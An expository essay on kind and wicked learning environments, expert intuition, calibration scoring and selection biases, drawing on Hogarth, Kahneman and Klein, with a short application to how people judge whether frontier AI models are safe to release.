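# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments: When Expert Intuition Can Be Trusted, and What This Means for Judging Frontier AI Safety

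## What are kind and wicked learning environments?

In the psychology of judgment, a learning environment is the conditions under which a person gains experience, meaning what they see, what they do about it, and what they find out afterwards. The psychologist Robin Hogarth divided these environments into kind ones, where experience can produce accurate intuitions, and wicked ones, where the intuitions it produces are likely to be wrong. Hogarth introduced the idea in the book *Educating Intuition* (2001), using a story about a doctor.

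The doctor worked in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century and had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He believed that the tongue gave the disease away, so he felt patients' tongues before making his gloomy forecasts. The patients duly fell ill. He had not washed his hands. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, take the story from the medical author Lewis Thomas, who called the doctor "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary". (Typhoid Mary was Mary Mallon, a New York cook who had no symptoms and infected dozens of people.)

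The doctor's definite predictions came true time after time, so he had good reason, given what he could see, to trust himself, and more practice would only have made him surer. He concluded that tongues reveal typhoid early, when in fact his fingers were spreading it. Psychologists call this a treatment effect: acting on a judgment changes the outcome, which makes the judgment look better or worse than it was.

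*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) gives a much milder example. Someone smiles at an acquaintance, gets a smile back and concludes that the acquaintance likes them. If they hadn't smiled first, the acquaintance might not have smiled either, and they would have formed a less favorable impression.

### Hogarth's definitions

In the 2001 book, a kind learning environment is one where feedback is accurate, plentiful and directly links outcomes to the relevant judgments or actions. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. When Hogarth restated the distinction a year later, he also stressed that people in kind environments get prompt feedback, and warned that people in wicked ones can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

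Misleading feedback affects learning differently from missing feedback. A doctor who never found out what happened to his patients would have learned nothing about tongues, and would probably have known that he hadn't. The typhoid doctor got plenty of feedback, but it misled him.

Hogarth, quoted by the education blogger Didau, contrasts two experts, a meteorologist and an emergency room physician. The meteorologist soon gets accurate feedback on each forecast. The physician has to decide quickly and mostly sees the patient's short-term response, so a treatment that helps for an hour but does harm over a month can look like a success.

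The 2015 paper defines the idea more generally. People gather experience in one situation, the learning setting, and use it in another, the target setting. An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked when it differs systematically. Noise alone therefore does not make an environment wicked. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can predict worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. They treat kindness as a matter of degree, and as necessary but not sufficient for accurate intuition, since people can still combine good information badly.

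### Cues, feedback and validity

Hogarth gives the example of a supermarket checkout. A clerk tells a shopper whose groceries usually cost about $100 that the total is $2,376.53. The shopper knows at once that something is wrong, without having added up the prices, because they can judge the bill by how full the cart looks. The cart's fullness is a cue, an observable sign that a person uses to judge something they cannot observe directly. A cart that looks a tenth fuller than usual suggests a bill about a tenth higher. The feedback is the correct total, which the shopper gets within minutes, every week, whatever they guessed.

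Shoppers can estimate a supermarket bill from how full the cart is because bills rise with the amount in the cart. Environmental validity is how well the available cues predict the outcome. It is a property of the environment, so it would be the same for a shopper who had never noticed the connection. If the same shopper judged a jeweller's bill by the size of the bag, the estimate would be badly wrong. The lessons from the supermarket were sound, but the target setting has changed.

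An environment can give good feedback and still have low validity. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists from rival schools, illustrates low validity with the stock market. Public information that could predict how a particular stock will do probably does not exist, because the price would already reflect it. Traders find out promptly and precisely whether a stock went up, but this feedback cannot teach them a skill if there is nothing to learn. In poker, any single hand is uncertain, but some bets are reliably better than others, so Kahneman and Klein count it as a high-validity game in which players can improve.

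### The popular meaning of "kind"

Many readers know these terms from *Range* (2019), the journalist David Epstein's book in praise of generalists, and in popular accounts "kind" often comes to mean rule-bound and repetitive. Epstein's definitions include accurate and rapid feedback, both in the passages quoted in Commoncog's *Range*, a critical summary of the book, and in Tes' *The problem of 'wicked' learning environments* (2020). But they list it last, after fixed rules, clear next steps and repeating patterns, and the standard examples are golf and chess. When an interviewer for Fatherly asked whether golf was a bad model for other learning because it meant practising the same movements over and over, Epstein answered "Pretty much" before going on to the rest of the list.

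Judging environments mainly by how repetitive they are would misclassify some kind ones as wicked and some wicked ones as kind. Weather has no rulebook and no two skies are identical, yet the meteorologist is Hogarth's example of someone well placed to develop good intuitions. The typhoid doctor worked in a wicked environment, even though his rounds were about as repetitive as golf, with the same ward, examination and disease. Epstein adds his own conclusion that early specialisation helps in kind environments and can backfire in wicked ones. Hogarth's distinction does not depend on this claim about careers and training, which, according to Commoncog, the book implies through anecdotes more than it argues.

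### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept an account of expert intuition from Herbert Simon, the economist and cognitive scientist. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", Simon wrote in 1992. On this account, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is recognizing something, just as a small child does when she sees an animal and knows it is a dog. The child could not say which features she recognized it by, but the animal must have those features and she must have seen dogs before.

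Simon was describing skilled intuition, a fast judgment that comes from recognising a pattern learned through experience. Hogarth defines intuition more broadly, as a response that people reach with little apparent effort and typically without conscious awareness. Both the nurse's hunches and the typhoid doctor's fit Hogarth's definition.

According to Kahneman and Klein, people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it is correct or the product of a crude mental shortcut. A person's confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality, so a few flimsy facts that all point the same way can make someone very sure. Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it, rather than by the person's confidence. Where outcomes are available, one can also check how often the person's judgments have been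 right.

### How to score a judgment

Scoring requires the judge to state a probability in advance. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated judge calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

Suppose a doctor who washes their hands predicts typhoid in 100 patients with 90% confidence each time, and 70 of the predictions prove right. A well-calibrated doctor would have got about 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Bad luck can't plausibly explain the gap, because if each prediction really had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the total would usually land within about three of 90. Seven right out of ten would be only weak evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated doctor would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

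The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, turns a whole record into one number. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always completely certain scores 0 if every prediction is right and 1 if every prediction is wrong. In the example, each of the 70 correct predictions adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, and dividing by the 100 predictions gives a score of 0.25.

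Someone who knew nothing would get the same score by saying 50% every time. The doctor did know something, since 70 of the 100 patients fell ill, but overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Saying 70% every time would have scored 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.7, and it measures how much the miscalibration worsened the doctor's score.

A doctor who says 70% for everyone is perfectly calibrated on these patients, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose which patients to isolate. That takes a separate ability, discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to cases where the event will happen than to cases where it won't. Suppose another doctor says 90% for each of the 70 patients who later fall ill and 60% for each of the 30 who stay well. This doctor has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, because all of the patients given 90% fell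 ill and none of those given 60% did.

| Forecasts for 100 patients, of whom 70 fall ill | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everyone | 20 points too high | None | 0.25 |
| 50% for everyone | 20 points too low | None | 0.25 |
| 70% for everyone | Exact | None | 0.21 |
| 90% for the 70 who fall ill, 60% for the 30 who stay well | Poor | Perfect | 0.115 |

The last doctor is the most useful of the four, because a colleague with access to the record could learn to read "90%" as yes and "60%" as no. Nobody could do this with a doctor who gives every patient the same number, since that number doesn't distinguish one patient from another.

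Brier scores depend on how common an event is, so they are hard to interpret when the event is rare. If something happens in 1% of cases, a forecaster who always says 1% scores 0.0099, and one who always says it can't happen scores 0.01. The scores are almost the same, although only the first forecaster has the risk right. Brier scores also don't account for whether the forecaster caused the outcome. The typhoid doctor would have scored close to 0, which is nearly perfect, even though he spread the disease he was predicting.

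### Two traditions, and a decision about AI

Psychologists have studied expert judgment in two traditions that were long critical of each other. One began with research on chess masters and, through fieldwork with fire commanders, became naturalistic decision making, Gary Klein's school, whose members study what good experts notice and novices miss. The other began with Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinical psychologists with simple statistical formulas, in which the formulas mostly did better, and led to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on "heuristics and biases". The two traditions disagree about how far to trust an experienced professional's judgment, and whether to replace it with a formula when one is available. This is partly because they use different standards. As Kahneman and Klein explain, the first school compares professionals with the best of their peers, while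 the second compares them with the best possible use of the same information, which is a harder test, so a clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than a formula.

People who decide whether an AI model is safe to release face a version of this question. It is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Before the public has used the model, someone at the company has to judge whether it will cause serious harm. Test results inform that judgment but don't settle it, and at some point an experienced person says whether the model seems fine. Whether that impression deserves any weight depends on where it came from. If it rests on many earlier models whose real behaviour later became known, it may be recognition in Simon's sense. If not, the person could be just as confident while in the typhoid doctor's position.

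Some problems with the feedback don't depend on how any particular company works. Hogarth notes that taking one action can prevent a person from learning what the alternatives would have led to. A company that holds a model back never finds out how the public release would have gone, so a false alarm can go uncorrected indefinitely. When a company adds safeguards because a reviewer was worried, and no harm follows, the reviewer may have been wrong, or the safeguards may have worked. If the safeguards worked, this is another treatment effect, one that makes a sound warning look mistaken. The small number of decisions is also a problem. If a reviewer made ten release decisions, all at 90% confidence, and got seven right, that record would not be enough to tell whether they were well calibrated or badly overconfident.

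## When do experts acquire intuition that can be trusted?

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they started work on their 2009 article. After several years, they found that they mostly agreed about when a professional's intuition can be trusted, and they subtitled the article "A Failure to Disagree". Their remaining differences were largely matters of taste. Kahneman admits to enjoying "the comeuppance of overconfident pseudo-experts", while Klein likes hearing about cases where bureaucratic decision procedures fail.

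### Validity and the chance to learn

On their account, people can develop skilled intuition only in an environment with enough validity. They also need an adequate chance to learn its cues, through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

An environment can meet one condition but not the other. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Such a building may well show signs that it is about to fail, but hardly any firefighters have had the chance to learn them. Stock traders, by contrast, get good feedback but can learn almost nothing from it.

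The amount of practice needed varies widely. The well-known figure of 10,000 hours comes from chess masters, but a child learns to tell dogs from cats with far less practice. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of the research, note that some players have reached grandmaster level in 3,000 hours. They add that researchers got the 10,000 figure by counting the hours of people who were already experts, so it may describe gifted people better than typical ones. Repetition also stops helping after a while, so a doctor who sees only simple cases stops improving.

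People can also learn from the experience of others, which Larrick and Feiler call collective learning. Medical students, for example, learn treatments from thousands of past studies before they meet patients. Collective learning makes the second condition easier to meet, because members of a profession can pool their feedback when none of them would get enough alone. It can also spread mistakes, as when doctors taught one another bloodletting for centuries.

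An expert's confidence doesn't show whether either condition is met. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, which a few seconds of arithmetic would show. Yet about half the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton gave a wrong intuitive answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. The wrong answer comes to mind as quickly and easily as a right one would. Similarly, a trader can be as confident that a share will rise as a fire commander is that a floor will collapse.

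### Chess masters, fire commanders and nurses

The evidence for skilled intuition starts with chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tested whether masters win because they calculate further ahead than other players by asking players to think aloud while they chose a move. The masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while weaker players looked at more moves but often never considered the best ones.

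In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players a chessboard and asked them to recall the position. Masters remembered positions from real games better than novices did, but they did no better when the pieces were placed at random. So their advantage comes from having learned what chess positions look like, not from better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take strong players about a decade of serious play to learn.

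Doctors who diagnose skin diseases seem to do something similar. In a 2004 experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman gave doctors a photograph of a skin condition, a list of every feature visible in the photograph, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees diagnosed more accurately when they read the list first. Experienced family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than with the photograph alone. The list was accurate, but some of the features on it were irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the experienced doctors had apparently learned to ignore them.

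Fire commanders are harder to study, because nobody can rerun a fire. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1986) studied how commanders decide well without time to compare options. Commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work they did it, if it had a flaw they modified it, and if they couldn't easily fix the flaw they moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making, and researchers have since found it among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations.

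In this process, experts use intuition to come up with an option and deliberate thought to check it. Klein is therefore more cautious about intuition than his reputation suggests. He told the business journal McKinsey Quarterly that people should treat a gut feeling as one important piece of data and never act on it without examining it.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't say how they did it. The researchers then took them through specific incidents in detail and drew out a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and turned them into a training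 programme for new nurses.

Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking the people who work with them. If firefighters say that a fire would have spread less under one captain than under another, the first captain counts as an expert. Kahneman and Klein think this is enough for most such studies, since it separates very good practitioners from mediocre ones with the same number of years behind them. Larrick and Feiler warn that an astrologer can impress other astrologers by reasoning fluently and consistently about the stars, without predicting anything correctly. They therefore count people as experts only if they repeatedly perform better than others.

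An excellent reputation can be undeserved, as the typhoid doctor's was. How much a reputation proves depends on what colleagues can see. Firefighters see how much of the building burned, so a captain's reputation probably depends partly on results. But captains face different fires, which makes their results hard to compare, and even the best captain in the brigade may often be wrong, or do worse than a simple formula.

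The evidence for the nurses' intuition is stronger, because a blood test doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. But we can't calculate a success rate from remembered incidents without knowing how many infants worried the nurses and turned out to be well. A nurse who worried about every infant would also catch every infection early. The fieldwork is good evidence of how experienced people decide, but weaker evidence of how often they are right. Much of the case for trusting fire commanders rests on the two conditions: burning buildings probably give warning signs, and commanders see a lot of fires.

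### Which professions develop expertise

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) compared professions in which experienced people perform well with those in which they perform poorly, and looked for differences in the work.

| | Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
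| Subject of the judgment | Things, which mostly stay the same | Behaviour, which changes |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower |
| Tasks | Repetitive | Unique |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Analysis | Objective analysis possible, problem can be split into parts | Subjective analysis only, problem can't be split |
| Decision aids | Common | Rare |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they did well at some of their tasks and badly at others.

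Shanteau used the contrast to explain why decision researchers had found experts flawed while cognitive scientists had found them impressive. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, whereas the cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in static fields such as physics. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, still use features of the task to explain why experts are more skilled in some fields than in others.

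We can't tell from the lists which features matter, because the features tend to occur together. For example, a grain inspector repeatedly judges objects that don't change and can check the answers, while a clinical psychologist judges people who do change and may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was right. Static subject matter can't be essential, though, since people learn to judge weather and fires, which change constantly. Some of the features may also be results of expertise. Decision aids, for instance, are common in fields where people already understand the problem well enough to build them.

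### Expertise in parts

Kahneman and Klein call the mixed results of nurses, physicians and auditors "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill in some of a profession's tasks and little or none in others. They believe it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable and much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Feedback is worse for signs of fraud, since an auditor who misses a well-hidden fraud may never find out. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* claims more broadly that many accounting tasks don't naturally provide enough learning for expert performance, and that competition ensures such performance only to a limited extent.

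Klein was thinking of experts who do the same job throughout but sometimes meet an unfamiliar situation, and he regards noticing that a case is abnormal as part of real expertise. Kahneman was thinking instead of people who use knowledge from one task to do another. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced. Larrick and Feiler similarly say that analysts can estimate what a company is worth from earnings and other cues, but that future changes in its share price are close to random. Both tasks involve the same company and much of the same information, so neither the analyst nor the client can easily tell where the analyst's skill ends.

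Weather forecasters are the best-documented example of a profession whose confidence matches its accuracy. Forecasters in the United States have attached probabilities to rain for decades, and they usually know by the next day whether it rained. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports results from US Weather Bureau sites across the country between April 1967 and March 1968, with more than 16,800 forecasts behind each calibration curve. For the period immediately after the forecast, the stated chance of rain differed from the observed frequency by an average of 3 percentage points. Two periods further ahead, the average error was 5 points, partly because forecasters gave fewer high probabilities when they were looking further ahead. Larrick and Feiler cite *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy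 and Winkler, 1977), which found that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. People in general, by comparison, are typically right about 70% of the time when they are 90% confident in a prediction.

Forecasters had not always been so good. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts and overestimated the chance of rain across most of the probability range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this was natural hedging, because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. Murphy attributed the later improvement partly to forecasters' growing experience with probabilities. He also noted that the 1967–68 figures came from forecasts made on the job, while some of the earlier ones came from experiments.

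These numbers are evidence of calibration more than of intuition, because forecasters use pressure readings, historical patterns and models. The numbers do show that people who state a probability every day and soon find out whether the event happened can learn how sure to be. Forecasters do better with routine temperature and rain than with hail, presumably because they get less practice with hail.

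### Skill in a game of chance

A valid environment can still involve a lot of luck. Researchers can measure how much in online poker, because websites record enormous numbers of hands. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) analysed a year of online games, with 456 million observations, each of one player in one hand. They ranked the 36,570 players who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months by their results, split them into ten equal groups, and compared how the groups did in the next six months. If poker were pure chance, the earlier ranking would not predict the later results.

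They measured results in big blinds (a compulsory bet that sets the stakes), added back the website's commission, and weighted players by the number of hands they played. The top group won 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands in the first period and 5.1 in the second, while the bottom group lost 36.1 and then 5.9. The gap shrank from about 69 to 11, so luck probably explains most of the original difference, but some of the difference lasted. In simulations, skill outweighed chance after about 1,500 hands.

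The result of a single hand is quick and clear, but it is weak evidence of whether the player bet well, because good bets often lose. Poker players make up for this by playing many hands. The busiest account in the data played about 765,000 hands in the year, or roughly 2,100 a day, so it passed the threshold of 1,500 hands in less than a day. A professional who makes 30 important decisions a year would need 50 years to make 1,500. The threshold would be different in another field, but the same problem arises wherever luck has a large effect on results and people make few decisions.

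Persistent results don't prove that the winners learned their skill by playing. Potter van Loon and colleagues found that people who played more hands had better results. They note that this could be because of experience or because losing players ran out of money.

### Is "validity" circular?

Kahneman and Klein define a valid environment in terms of cues and outcomes, without mentioning experts. This keeps the claim that experts need a valid environment from being circular, as it would be if an environment counted as valid whenever experts succeeded in it. Their reasoning is sometimes closer to circular, though. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, political experts were no better at long-range forecasting than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer from this consistent failure that the task is impossible. But those experts also got late, sparse and ambiguous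 feedback, so they could have failed even if there had been something to learn.

Baseball shows why it is unsafe to judge how predictable outcomes are from experts' record alone. Kahneman and Klein themselves mention that scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn, yet ignored important variables and let a player's appearance sway them. According to Larrick and Feiler, teams overvalued speed relative to hitting patience and power until statistical analysts corrected them. Useful cues had been available all along, so the scouts' record made players seem less predictable than they were.

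A better method is to leave the expert out and measure how well the cues predict the outcome. Researchers who follow the psychologist Egon Brunswik do this with a statistical model of the task. They call the result Rₑ, the correlation between the outcome and the best prediction that the model can make from the available cues. In a simplified form, with linear models of both the task and the judge, it fits into an equation for the judge's accuracy:

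rₐ ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here rₐ is the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes. G measures how closely the person's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, and Rₛ measures how consistently the person applies it. None of these can exceed 1. If Rₑ is 0.4, even a judge with perfect weights and consistency reaches an rₐ of only 0.4, and more training won't help unless it adds new cues. If Rₑ is 0.8 and rₐ is only 0.3, the cues allow much better judgments, but the judge either hasn't learned to weight them well or doesn't apply the weights consistently.

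Rₑ depends on which cues the researchers thought to measure. If someone had modeled infant infection from the published literature before anyone interviewed the nurses, the model would have left out cues the nurses were using, and the task would have looked less predictable than it was. A high Rₑ that holds up on new cases is therefore good evidence of validity, but a low one may only mean that nobody has measured the right cues.

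Calculating Rₑ also requires many cases with known outcomes. Without them, people have to argue from how the world works, as Kahneman and Klein do about stock prices. Their argument is less precise than a correlation, but it isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on how well traders have done.

The two conditions don't specify how much validity is enough, so Klein and Kahneman can agree on both and still disagree about whether to trust intuition in a particular business decision. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that decisions about acquisitions or entering new markets don't have high validity, but have enough structure that executives should listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier of intuition about any problem that is unique or nearly so.

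### Can people learn in messy fields?

Cedric Chin, who writes about business expertise, objects to treating messy fields as hopeless. In Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, he distinguishes ill-structured fields from wicked learning environments, which people often confuse. A field is ill-structured when cases with the same name vary widely. Two heart attacks can look different, and so can two companies with a "competitive advantage", whereas the method for solving a quadratic equation is the same every time. Whether a learning environment is wicked depends on the feedback, so someone in an ill-structured field can keep careful track of how their decisions turn out, while someone in a well-structured field might never find out.

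Chin draws on cognitive flexibility theory, a theory of how experts handle cases unlike any they have seen, which grew out of work on training doctors faster. According to the theory, experts rely less on general principles and more on comparison, combining parts of many earlier cases to reach an answer. Learners in fields where such cases arise should therefore study a wide variety of cases in detail. Chin adds that people can improve their own feedback, for example by writing down their reasons for a decision and reviewing them once they know the outcome. A hospital could also tell emergency doctors how their patients fared later.

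Some experimental evidence suggests that experts can do well on messy problems. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* describes a controlled experiment on a complex, moderately ill-structured problem. The experts chose fewer pieces of information than the novices, but more diagnostic ones, and their judgments were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another. The researchers argue that experts' advantage should be largest on moderately ill-structured problems and smallest on those with very much or very little structure. Presumably, novices can also solve highly structured problems, and problems with very little structure have too little order for experience to help.

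Chin's objection works against anyone who uses "wicked" to mean messy, or who treats poor feedback as a permanent feature of a field. It has much less force against Kahneman and Klein, who already list validity and the chance to learn as separate conditions. Better feedback can supply that chance, but it can't create a relationship between cues and outcomes where none exists. Chin uses investing as an example and points out that investors keep decision journals more often than most people do, but this doesn't show that the journals make anyone better at picking stocks. If price changes are close to random, the most a stock-picker could learn from a journal is to stop trusting their own picks.

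## How does experience breed confident error?

A stock-picker who studies nearly random prices learns nothing useful. The typhoid doctor was worse off, because he learned something definite and false. Hogarth and colleagues explain errors like his by the differences between the learning setting and the target setting.

### Six ways the settings can match or differ

Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants. The manager learns from past applicants and applies the lessons to new ones. To do this, the manager has to assume, if only implicitly, which group the lessons hold for, such as all graduates or only those from the local university. Hogarth and colleagues distinguish six cases.

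| Case | Hiring example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | Test scores predict performance exactly | Kind |
| Match with random noise | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Missing data | The manager sees performance only for people who scored above 10, because nobody hired the rest | Wicked |
| Changed population | The local university has lowered its admission standards, so high scorers no longer apply, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
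| Outcomes altered by treatment | People who scored above 10 get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance | Wicked |
| No relation | The manager judges applicants by their looks, which have nothing to do with performance | Wicked |

When data are missing, the manager can't tell how the low scorers would have done. The missing data can also make a good test look bad. Suppose scores and performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants. Among the top-scoring tenth, the correlation is only about 0.23, because these people's scores are so similar. A manager who checked the test against only the people hired might throw it out even though it is useful.

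Data can be missing even if the manager did nothing to remove them. This happens whenever people have to predict beyond the range they have seen, for example when a company tests an AI model under conditions unlike those it will later be used in.

How much a changed population matters depends on what the manager wants to predict. If a given score means what it used to, the manager can still use it to judge individual applicants, but will expect too many excellent ones. A manager who relies on the university's reputation and ignores the scores will overrate most of its graduates. But change alone doesn't make an environment wicked. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can learn the cycle of the seasons from experience, since past years show how the weather will change.

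The "no relation" case is harder to classify. If the manager had seen how a fair sample of good-looking and plain employees performed, the sample would have shown no relation, just as there would be none among new applicants. The settings would match, making this an extreme case of random noise, which counts as kind. The case makes more sense as a wicked one if the manager's belief about looks comes from experience of something else, such as how well people get on at parties.

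Hogarth and colleagues use the classification to identify what caused an error. They attribute errors in a kind environment to the person, but in a wicked one the information can cause the error, although the person's actions may have distorted that information.

### Noise and mismatch

Kahneman and Klein would not trust intuition formed in a very noisy environment, even one that Hogarth and colleagues call kind, so anyone who takes "kind" to mean that intuition can be trusted will trust some people they shouldn't. Noise and mismatch are separate problems. The typhoid doctor faced a severe mismatch with almost no noise, while stock traders can face a great deal of noise without any mismatch.

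More experience makes a weak relation easier to detect through noise, but it doesn't make the relation stronger. Suppose that 60% of high scorers on a test succeed in the job, compared with 50% of low scorers. A manager who has hired 20 of each may well miss the difference, because the low scorers will do at least as well about three times in ten by luck. With 1,000 of each, luck would almost never hide it. Even then, the manager can't tell which high scorers will succeed, and predicting success for all of them will be wrong about 40% of the time.

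Now suppose that the test predicts nothing, and high scorers do better only because the company gives them mentors. The manager will see the same 60% and 50%. Hiring more people in the same way will make these figures more precise, but the manager will still credit the test with what the mentors did. Noise and mismatch often occur together, and a larger sample can reduce the noise but not the mismatch.

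### A manager with 80 successes out of 100

The error can be larger when the manager never sees the people who were turned down. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and half would succeed, whatever their test scores. The manager hires the 100 with the highest scores and gives them mentors, who raise their success rate to 80%.

| Group | Succeed | Fail | Does the manager see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
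| 100 hired, with mentors | 80 | 20 | Yes |
| 900 rejected, if hired without mentors | 450 | 450 | No |
| 900 rejected, if hired with mentors | 720 | 180 | No |

The manager sees 80 of 100 hires succeed and concludes that the test works. But 80% of the rejected applicants would also have succeeded with mentors, so hiring at random would have worked just as well. After 100 hires, the manager's figure of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. After 10,000, the margin would be less than one point, and the manager would seem to have even more reason to trust the test.

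The psychologist Hillel Einhorn worked out the general argument with Hogarth in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). They wanted to explain why people are so confident in judgments that research had repeatedly found to be poor. They began with a line from La Rochefoucauld, the seventeenth-century French writer: "Everyone complains of his memory and no one complains of his judgment."

Their argument starts from the fact that people usually make such judgments in order to act on them. A manager hires the applicants who seem good and rejects the others, which determines the outcomes the manager will see. Nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

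People also often don't look for the missing information. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) connects this to how people remember outcomes. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, the psychologist William Estes found that people kept track of how often something had happened rather than how likely it was. To turn a count into a probability, they would also have to remember the times it didn't happen, which takes more attention and memory. A manager may therefore remember many successful hires without asking what proportion of all applicants would have succeeded.

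The number of successes also depends on several things besides the quality of the judgment:

- **The base rate**, which is the proportion of all applicants who would succeed. If 80% would succeed anyway, a manager who chooses at random will average 80 successes in 100 hires, without any mentors.
- **The selection ratio**, which is the proportion of applicants the manager hires. Suppose that half of all applicants would succeed and that scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance, again with bell curves. About 60% of hires succeed if the manager takes the top half, and about 71% if the manager takes only the top tenth. The manager's judgment is equally good in both cases.
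- **Treatment effects**, such as the mentors' help.

These successes make the manager more confident, and the manager keeps hiring the same way, so there is still no evidence of how rejected applicants would have performed. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined these factors with different levels of judgmental ability. In the model, people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. This makes it plausible that ordinary success can sustain a useless method, but it doesn't show how many real managers are in this position.

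Someone might understand all this and still choose not to test their judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can predict which customers will tip well, and serves them better. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions will come true whether or not he can tell who tips well. He could test himself by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is right, the experiment will cost him money.

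The personnel manager could do something similar by hiring 20 of the rejected applicants and giving them mentors too. On average 16 of them would succeed, the same rate as among the high scorers. The company would be no worse off, since the test is useless, but the manager doesn't know that and expects to be hiring 20 weak employees. Einhorn and Hogarth cite the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who observed that experiments are the most powerful way to learn how things are related but also the least feasible. People mostly rely on unaided judgment instead, and seem not to realise how inadequate it is.

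Hogarth and colleagues think people usually assume that what they have seen matches what they will face. This assumption is easy to make, and often good enough when people only need to know roughly which option is better. They also point out that even someone who knows that data are missing may have no clear way to correct for them. The manager's 100 results are compatible with a useless test, a good test or even a harmful one, depending on how the 900 missing applicants would have done.

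### Survivors, sold-out shops and hot stoves

Missing outcomes can mislead people who never select anyone. Failed businesses close, so someone who looks at existing businesses will overestimate the chance that a new one succeeds, an error called survivorship bias. Mutual fund companies create the same problem when they drop their worst funds. Suppose five of a company's ten funds return 10% and the other five return 2%, for an average of 6%. If the company closes three of the weak funds, the remaining seven average 7.7%, although no fund has done any better. Journalists who study only successful companies to learn what makes a business succeed have a similar problem, since failed companies may have done the same things.

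Sometimes people see an outcome only up to a limit, which statisticians call censoring. A manager notices when an employee fails to finish the assigned work, but seldom learns how much more an employee who finishes could have done. The same happens when a shop sells out. Suppose a baker makes 50 loaves a day, and customers want 40 on half the days and 70 on the others. The baker sells an average of 45 a day, while customers want an average of 55. A baker who mistook sales for demand and cut production to 45 would then sell an average of only 42.5, which would seem to justify another cut.

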